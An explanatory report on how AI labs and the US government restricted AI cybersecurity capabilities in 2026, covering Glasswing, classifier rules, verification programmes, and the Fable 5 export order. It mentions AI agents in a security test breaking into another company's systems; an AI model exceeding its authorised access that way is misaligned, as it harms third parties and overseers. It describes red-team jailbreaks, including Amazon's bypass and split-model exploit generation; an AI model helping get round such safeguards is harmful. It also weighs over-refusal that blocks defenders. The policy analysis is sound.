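Defenders lose their head start when attackers get a comparable model, which doesn't necessarily happen when another careful company builds one. OpenAI put strict safeguards on its public models and gave versions with fewer restrictions only to vetted defenders. Unless attackers got past those safeguards, GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's lead but not the defenders' head start. That head start ends when someone releases a comparable model with weak safeguards or as open weights, or steals one. In June, Anthropic's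 *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and could release them without adequate safeguards. The earliest date in that forecast was December 2026, when most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known patch.

### Could other models find the same flaws?

If public models could already do what Mythos Preview did, withholding it would have protected very little. Three days after the launch, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, raised the possibility that the real risks already existed. Anthropic accepts part of this, saying that many generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they cannot exploit vulnerabilities as well as Mythos Preview can.

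The Firefox figures fit that description. Mozilla had also searched an earlier version of the browser with the public Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws. The comparison is rough because the versions differed and Mozilla may not have put the same effort into both searches.

Epoch AI checked Anthropic's claims against about fifteen security benchmarks. It treated finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate skills, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. This supports Anthropic's decision, because attackers need an exploit, while defenders can often repair a flaw without one. Defenders outside the project could still find many of the flaws in their software with a public model, as businesses did with Opus 4.7.

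A fair attempt to match the OpenBSD result would have to run another model on the whole program, without hints about where to look, and count its false alarms and costs. Showing a model the few faulty lines and asking what is wrong with them is much easier, because most of the work is finding those lines. A fair test is also harder to run now that the flaw is public, because a newer model may have seen the answer in training.

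### Choosing the partners

Anthropic picked the first partners and did not publish a scoring system or a list of rejected candidates. Its stated criterion for the June expansion was that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those admitted.

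The criterion is sensible if access must be limited, because fixing a flaw at Microsoft protects more people than fixing one at a small firm. But it also favours organisations that are already large.

Outsiders tried to influence the choice. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that the White House urged Anthropic not to widen access, on national security grounds. Anthropic says it worked closely with the US government before the June expansion, but does not say how much influence officials had over the choice of individual members.

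Axios argued that selective access lets AI companies sell dangerous capabilities while keeping them from attackers, and helps those companies decide which security firms succeed. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day. Competitors that had to wait were at a disadvantage, however skilled their staff. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work, which partly supports the view that no company should decide who gets access.

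A harsher complaint came from a blogger, quoted in a comment on Schneier's post, who asked why Anthropic did not attach a patch to every report and thought the practice looked like "pressure to pay for protection". The comparison is unfair, because Anthropic does not charge maintainers for its reports. But Anthropic sells Claude Security, which finds flaws and suggests repairs, and every announcement of thousands of new flaws helps to advertise it. By June many partners were using Mythos to write patches, so Anthropic could presumably have drafted more patches for volunteer maintainers too. They would still have had to check each one, because a bad patch can break a program or create a new vulnerability.

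### What outsiders could check

Schneier objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release details, which he saw as asking the public to trust the company. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found by April had no patch, and publishing them would have revealed them to attackers.

Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and even a tiny change to the document produces a different string. Anthropic publishes the hash of each flaw's description before the description itself, so anyone can later recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not altered the text. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, and entries Anthropic withdraws stay visible.

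This is a real but narrow check. A matching hash cannot show that a flaw was serious or that Mythos Preview found it. It also does not fully establish when the flaw was found, because the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

Other evidence is stronger. Public vulnerability databases had issued 733 identifiers for the flaws by November, and anyone can examine the repaired code once an entry is open. AISI tested the model directly, and its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up over earlier frontier models. The outside firms that confirm the flaws know more than the public does, but they work for Anthropic. Nobody outside the project can verify the total of 10,000 flaws in partners' software or how many of them the partners have fixed. Anthropic could publish the number fixed without naming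 any products.

### Google withholds Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September Google announced its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, and gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company wanted to prevent misuse by hackers and would gather testers' feedback before a wide release. Google also gave the US government early access, which it described as voluntary. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the company's scheme for defenders such as governments and healthcare providers. It makes the same case as Anthropic and uses the same phrase, "head start".

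However, Google had planned a wide release from the beginning. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying customers would get access next, with no date for everyone else. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October, 13 days after the first announcement. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, and 63 days passed before it offered Fable 5, a related model with safeguards.

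Thirteen days is long enough to learn from testers whether the safeguards work, but too short for much patching. Anthropic's average for a single serious flaw is two weeks, and maintainers normally get 90 days. Google relied mainly on Argon's own safeguards, which it designed to block help with cyberattacks. For the longer term, it keeps a separate set of Gemini models for security work and lets only some Fairwind partners use them.

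## Rules for scanning code with public AI models

Most people who write or maintain software never joined Project Glasswing, so the security help they get from AI depends on the rules for public models. In July 2026 Anthropic published its rules for Claude Fable 5. The company sorted security work into four categories by weighing how much each kind of work helps attackers against how much it helps defenders.

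| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wanted the classifier to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power or water system, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (mock attacks that a system's owner has authorised), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models would struggle to find | Block requests until Anthropic can limit this work to people it trusts |
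| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services that a public website exposes, testing encryption protocols for research, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Repairing a known flaw, debugging, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow requests |

Defenders also do some of the prohibited work, such as testing a company's antivirus software by trying to evade it. Anthropic prohibits this work anyway because it could do great harm and is common in real attacks. Whether high-risk work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner has agreed, which the classifier can't check.

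In practice the classifier did not follow the categories closely. Anthropic listed malware analysis as benign in July, but warned in the October version of its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, that its classifiers might interrupt this work. SecurityBrief US quotes a practitioner whose team found that ordinary security terms often triggered a switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. One of these terms was CVE, the standard label for a publicly listed vulnerability, which defenders use constantly.

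### Flaws that only one model can find

Anthropic in principle allowed Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find. Its classifier was supposed to block requests to find those that only Fable 5 could find.

This applies the idea of uplift, because attackers can already find any flaw that several public models can find. Anthropic was mainly worried about very complex flaws that usually only top security experts can find.

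The line makes sense as a description of risk, but a classifier can't easily apply it, partly because it moves whenever a rival's model improves. Suppose Fable 5 is the only public model that can find a certain flaw. If a rival releases a model next week that also finds it, Fable 5 should start reporting the flaw, even though neither the flaw nor Fable 5 has changed. Anthropic intends this, but its staff would have to test every important new model and adjust the classifier each time. Until they did, attackers could find the flaw with the rival's model while Fable 5 still withheld it from defenders.

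A bigger problem is that nobody knows before a scan what it will find. A request to check code for security problems reads the same whether the code contains an obvious mistake, a flaw that only Fable 5 can find, or no flaw. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information, but it would still have to judge whether other models could have found the same flaw. The only sure way to tell would be to run them on the same code. Blocking the answer partway through could even help an attacker by suggesting that the code contains a flaw worth looking for.

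The July rule also kept maintainers from learning about the flaws they were least likely to find on their own. Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing to give defenders time to repair such flaws, but most maintainers had no access to the model that could find the flaws.

### A maintainer scans a library

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small open-source library that reads image files, and the library has two flaws. Several public models would find the first, a missing check on file size. The second appears only when a program calls three functions in an unusual order, and Fable 5 is the only public model that can find it.

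In July the maintainer gives Fable 5 the code and asks it to find security problems. The request falls partly in the low-risk category and partly in the high-risk one, though neither the maintainer nor Anthropic can know that yet. If the classifier blocks the request, Opus 4.8 answers it, reporting the missing check but overlooking the other flaw. The maintainer sees a notice that a different model answered, but not what that model overlooked. If the classifier lets the request through and then works as Anthropic intended, Fable 5 reports the missing check and the classifier holds back the rest.

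Either way, the maintainer fixes one flaw and may reasonably believe the library is now safe. Saying that they maintain the library doesn't help much, because anyone can download the code and make the same claim.

### From finding flaws to writing exploits

Anthropic soon stopped applying this line to source code. Opus 5, released on 24 July, let every user search source code for vulnerabilities, according to MindFort's *How good is Fable 5 for cybersecurity*. Fable 5.1 did the same from 1 September, so the maintainer could now learn about both flaws.

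Tests that Anthropic ran with safeguards switched off help explain the change. In one, the models tried to find and exploit flaws in 228 open-source projects. Anthropic gave them starting points in the code but no clues about particular flaws. In another, the models tried to write exploits for crashes in an older version of Firefox.

| Result | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source trials in which the model found a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
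| Open-source trials with the top score for exploiting a flaw | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 245 | 221 | 131 |

In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 found flaws as often as the Mythos models, so blocking source code scans on Fable 5.1 would have withheld little that Opus 5 didn't already offer. The stronger models were much better at writing exploits, and Anthropic kept its restrictions on that. However, the models may differ in how well they find the rare, complex flaws that had worried Anthropic in July. The test could easily miss such a difference because it used starting points in the code where Anthropic already knew that some input caused a crash, and it counted any serious memory error as a find.

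Anthropic still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Programmers write source code, which is then compiled into the form that a computer runs. Software companies often sell the compiled program and keep the source code private, so someone with the source code probably works for the owner, while someone with only the compiled program may be looking for a way to break in. Anthropic says attackers search compiled programs for vulnerabilities more often than defenders do.

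This distinction suits commercial software better than open-source software, whose source code attackers can read as easily as maintainers can. It also blocks some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check a medical scanner it has bought but probably has only the compiled program. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have harmless reasons for such searches.

Fable 5.1 screens requests in two stages. A simple detector reads the model's internal activity and flags any conversation that seems to concern security. A separate AI model then examines the flagged conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's tests, this system blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's, but still more than Opus 5's, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

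The company does let Fable 5.1 write an input that demonstrates a flaw, so the maintainer could ask for an image file that crashes the library, but not for one that takes over a user's computer. The crash is usually enough to locate and repair the problem. A working exploit would also show how serious the flaw is, which matters to a maintainer with 40 other reports to read.

The separation helps only if attackers can't easily get the exploit elsewhere. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. Its testers sent more than 6,500 requests and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one by combining harmless-looking material from Fable 5.1 with work from a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own, in which case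 Fable 5.1 added little. But the testers worked only on known vulnerabilities. An attacker who used Fable 5.1 to find a new flaw and another model to exploit it would gain more from Fable 5.1.

By December the rules had changed only slightly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scan source code, but may pass requests for exploits, searches of compiled programs and penetration tests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 helps with routine security work, though Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates". Anthropic doesn't charge for security requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, but does charge for blocked biology requests, on the grounds that it wrongly blocks fewer of them.

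### Two programmes for security workers

Security workers whose requests keep getting blocked can ask to have their identity checked through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. The OpenAI program is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak.

In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach as more open than Anthropic's. OpenAI was checking identities so that it could offer its security tools widely, while Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations. Both companies have since changed their rules. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages.

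| | Anthropic's programme | OpenAI's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, with a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Checks on individuals | Government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work | Identity check, a minimum age of 18, a paid plan and a physical security key |
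| Newest models with fewer restrictions for individuals | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Work for clients | Needs separate approval | Not allowed, though OpenAI has a separate partner programme |

Defense Access covers tasks such as responding to a break-in, analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The maintainer from the example could qualify as an individual and then use Mythos 5.2 to confirm the second flaw, but would still not be allowed to develop an exploit.

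Writing exploits requires Red Team Access, which Anthropic gives only to organisations, for up to 75 people each. Each organisation must carry out background checks and use devices it controls. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been in business for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.

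Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight controls and transfers between banks. It covers at most 25 people per organisation. The US government helps Anthropic review each new application, and there is no target for how long this takes.

OpenAI's tiers divide the work similarly. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the Blue tier to most defenders and offers Red for authorised security testing and checking whether flaws are exploitable. Only organisations can apply for Red.

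Anthropic and OpenAI have partly switched positions since April. A freelance bug hunter who passes Anthropic's checks can use its newest Mythos model with fewer restrictions. With Daybreak Blue, the same person gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards.

Applicants may also find it hard to predict the outcome. Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates, whether someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns, but an honest security firm could still be rejected because of where it is based. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region, and it won't approve applicants in the regions it excludes. Neither company names the countries affected.

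Approved users can also lose access because of vetting errors. OpenAI discovered an error in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts it affected. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, but didn't promise to approve them. If OpenAI finds someone ineligible, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. One of its help pages includes Opus 5.5 in every tier, but another says the model isn't available in the programme.

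Even so, these programmes are easier to join than the ones for biology. A volunteer with a passport and a paid plan can apply to either company for access for security work, while OpenAI won't consider independent biologists for access to GPT-Rosalind.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

On 1 September OpenAI gave its Astra model the highest rating for security risk, Critical, which none of its earlier models had received. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In tests by OpenAI's experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser.

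OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is now much harder to jailbreak. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's security jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high risk, so two people may get different answers to the same question.

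At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI said Blue users would follow. As of December, Blue users still get Astra's standard safeguards unless their organisation also has Red approval. OpenAI says it is working on this and suggests GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna in the meantime.

OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would stop some legitimate efforts to repair flaws, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026). The company's safeguards could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

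Some of those interruptions come from a system that monitors the model itself for unauthorised actions. OpenAI had reason to worry about these because agents taking one of its security tests had broken into another company's systems. Checking a user's identity does not prevent such actions, so the model may need some restrictions even when a fully trusted defender is using it.

### The case for favouring defenders

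Researchers use the term "differential access" for distributing AI's security abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Under this strategy, a developer promotes weaker abilities to everyone, gives riskier ones to users it has checked, and limits the most dangerous to a few. At every level, the developer tries to get the model to useful defenders as well as keep it away from criminals.

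Supporters argue that equal access wouldn't produce equal benefits. A ransomware gang can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may have nobody who knows how to use it and may need weeks to install a fix without disrupting patient care.

But refusing everyone would also favour attackers. Some could steal a model, build their own or use an open-weight one, while law-abiding defenders had no access. A developer should therefore prioritise people whose work protects many others, such as the maintainers of widely used libraries. It can help a hospital by giving access to the hospital's security firm.

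The strategy requires a developer to judge both the model and the applicants well. Checking applicants takes time and paperwork, and a skilled defender without the right documents may be turned away. Early access also achieves little if nobody installs the patches, as Glasswing's experience with open-source software suggests.

### The case for wide access with monitoring

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that restrictions make people less safe. He wants companies to offer their strongest security abilities widely, watch for abuse and respond to it quickly.

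Saxe thinks defenders stand to gain more from AI than attackers do. Defenders are more numerous and have far more computing power, and they control the software under attack, so they can scan it before release. Skilled attackers have less to gain because they can already break into almost any organisation. He also notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for years without transforming crime.

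He adds that restrictions on closed models do little to stop attackers, who can use open-weight models that are only months behind. Attackers can remove the refusals from those models and train them further for attacks without any company seeing it. They have little reason to depend on a closed model whose owner keeps records and can suspend their accounts.

This last point is persuasive about professional criminals planning long campaigns, but less so about someone who needs a closed model only once, for an exploit that an open model can't write. Monitoring might identify that person only after the model has answered. Saxe's evidence about past crime is also of limited use here, since earlier tools for writing deceptive emails are a poor guide to models that can write exploits for unknown flaws. And even if skilled attackers gain little, wide access might bring less skilled ones up to their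 level.

Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that attackers would benefit, but thinks it is far more dangerous for much of the world's software to depend on models under Chinese influence. His proposal is hard to reconcile with his case for monitoring, because a company can't monitor its model once people run it on their own machines.

His practical priorities are easier to reconcile with restrictions. He wants defenders to use AI to deal with ordinary weaknesses such as out-of-date software, exposed administrator pages and accounts protected only by a password. Public models can already help with most of this, and fixes such as turning on a second login check don't require an exploit.

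### What would decide between them

Saxe and the supporters of differential access both want defenders to have good tools soon. Much of their disagreement is about measurable facts, starting with which AI models attackers use. Vetting the users of closed models would protect little if intruders mostly use open-weight ones. But if intruders often use closed models and finish before anyone notices, monitoring alone would look inadequate. AI companies could help by publishing how far users had got before the companies suspended them.

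The two sides could also compare how fast attackers and defenders move. For each serious flaw, researchers could record when someone found it, when a repair came out, when most users had installed the repair and when the first attack came. Wide access would look better if it shortened the time to repair by more than it shortened the time to attack. The companies would also need to report how many legitimate security workers they had blocked or rejected, since the repairs those people couldn't finish are part of the harm restriction does.

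Anthropic's rule changes are a rough test of Saxe's view. If attacks through newly discovered flaws in open-source software had risen much faster than repairs after Anthropic opened source code scanning to everyone with Opus 5 in July, that would be evidence against it. But the effect of one model would be hard to isolate, because rivals released new models in the same months.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

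PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

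By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of large-scale attacks.

The episode supports Anthropic's decision to allow source code scanning. PHP's source code is public, and other companies' models helped find the flaws, so blocking Claude from scanning it would have left defenders with one less tool without keeping the flaws hidden.

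Saxe could point out that defenders using AI reported the flaws in time for the developers to prepare fixes, and that the feared disaster had not happened five days later. This is good evidence for wide access if the researchers used the public versions of the models, but equally good evidence for vetting if they had special approval.

Supporters of differential access could reply that the most dangerous period began when the flaws became known. Attackers then only had to write exploits, which the companies still restrict their models from doing. Those restrictions may have slowed attackers down. Websites may also have installed the repairs quickly, or attackers may have needed more than five days to prepare. The restrictions did not stop everyone, because somebody had a working exploit by 26 October.

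The leak also shows a risk of differential access. Developers who keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it give defenders the same kind of head start, and here they lost part of it because someone leaked information. A scheme that shares dangerous abilities with thousands of vetted people has many more ways to fail.

It would help most to know how the people who broke into the decoy servers wrote their exploits. If they used an open-weight model, the limits on closed models hindered defenders without protecting the websites. But if they tried closed models first and lost days to refusals, the limits gave website owners time to install the repairs.

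## The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic writes its own rules for security work, but in June 2026 the US government overruled the company's judgement that Claude Fable 5 was safe to release. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

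### How the order came about

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government several times it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that officials did not object. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites another person close to Anthropic, who said that the government had helped to test the model and approved its release.

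Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on the evening of 11 June that its researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides describe the next few hours differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then acted reluctantly.

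These accounts could all be true. Anthropic may have refused because it thought the evidence was weak, while officials took the refusal as a sign that the company did not take the risk seriously.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Lutnick required a licence for transfers to any "'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have helped fix the problem.

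### What the government thought the danger was

Officials gave only brief reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "diversion risks", meaning that the models might reach the wrong users. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He denied basing it on a phone call. Neither official published the technical evidence.

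Sacks gave a more specific reason, saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so if Fable 5's safeguards failed completely, the public would have abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they fell below the level Mythos had set. On this view, the fact that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard within days of the launch mattered more than what they had obtained, because the next person to try might get further.

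This is a reasonable worry about Fable 5, but it does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted defenders. A separate concern may have played a part. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. If that concern contributed to the order, improving Fable 5's safeguards would have solved only part of the problem.

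### Anthropic's reply and the outside experts

In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only the requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless.

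In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day of the order, Anthropic also objected to the standard it thought the government was applying. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Many outside specialists agreed with Anthropic, which had an interest in finding that its model was safe. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that the behaviour in Amazon's report was ordinary defensive work. She wrote that removing it would make the model worse at repairing software, and that foreign models could still do the same.

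Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. They argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Stamos thinks Fable 5 could help demonstrate a flaw, but only the Mythos models could turn that demonstration into a fully autonomous attack.

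The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it may seem. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and Anthropic had chosen her. Most of the other signatories could judge from experience what rival models could do, which was the main point in dispute, but not how close someone was to a more serious jailbreak.

The signatories also said that the best models were gone and that other models could do what had alarmed the government. Both claims can be true, because Fable 5 could be better overall without being better at the tasks in Amazon's report. The loss was clearer for members of Project Glasswing, who lost access to Mythos 5 while they were repairing critical software.

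The administration did not publish a technical answer. According to Axios, it described Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", although she sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees.

### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and those requests then went to Opus 4.8.

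The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security. Officials could test these models and their safeguards with Anthropic's staff before a wide release. The company would also report significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for testing and provide computing power for joint research. Some of this work had already been going on for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic conceded.

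In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the stricter classifier interrupted defenders' daily work and that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. She also expected other American developers to make their filters oversensitive to avoid similar orders.

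The restriction did not last long at Anthropic. After the rule changes described in the previous section, Fable 5.1 openly offered much the same kind of help that had led to the shutdown. Either the original danger had been small or rival models had since reduced it.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores jailbreaks on four axes. Anthropic had begun developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

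| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do as much | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | One vulnerability | Many different targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many attempts | One or two attempts |
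| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a technique its finder keeps secret | Already public |

Assessors add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

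*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. Getting a model to reproduce an attack from a common tutorial is rated CJS-0.

A jailbreak's level can also fall over time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example from the first section, the same jailbreak drops to CJS-0 once other tools can find the flaw.

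If Anthropic's tests of other models were right, Amazon's finding would also be rated CJS-0. But a government official could accept that rating and still worry that the safeguard would soon fail more seriously, because the scale mainly measures what a jailbreak has already made possible.

The discoverability axis also fits badly with the government's stated fear. A technique that takes months of specialist work gets the lowest score, which makes sense if the likely attackers are ordinary criminals. But a foreign military intelligence agency can do months of specialist work and would keep the technique secret. Assessors could raise the level to allow for this, but that would rely on their own judgement, which the scale was supposed to make less necessary.

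The draft also does not specify a level at which a developer should withdraw a model or a government should intervene. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the think tank CNAS proposes a public process that would come closer to doing so. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate its severity. His axes resemble Anthropic's, but one of them measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. The government would then choose a response to match the severity, from a repair to identity checks or a full shutdown. Testing rival models first would have settled the main factual dispute about Fable 5 before anyone lost access.

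### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. It had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick also relied on a power to control emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

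Access to Fable 5 is hard to classify as an export because users don't receive the model. They send a prompt to Anthropic's computers and get an answer, while the model's files stay on those computers. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

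The department could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. The essay also notes that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users from particular countries, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries.

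In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He called the legal authority for the order plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

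The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted it a week later, which left the judge much less to decide.

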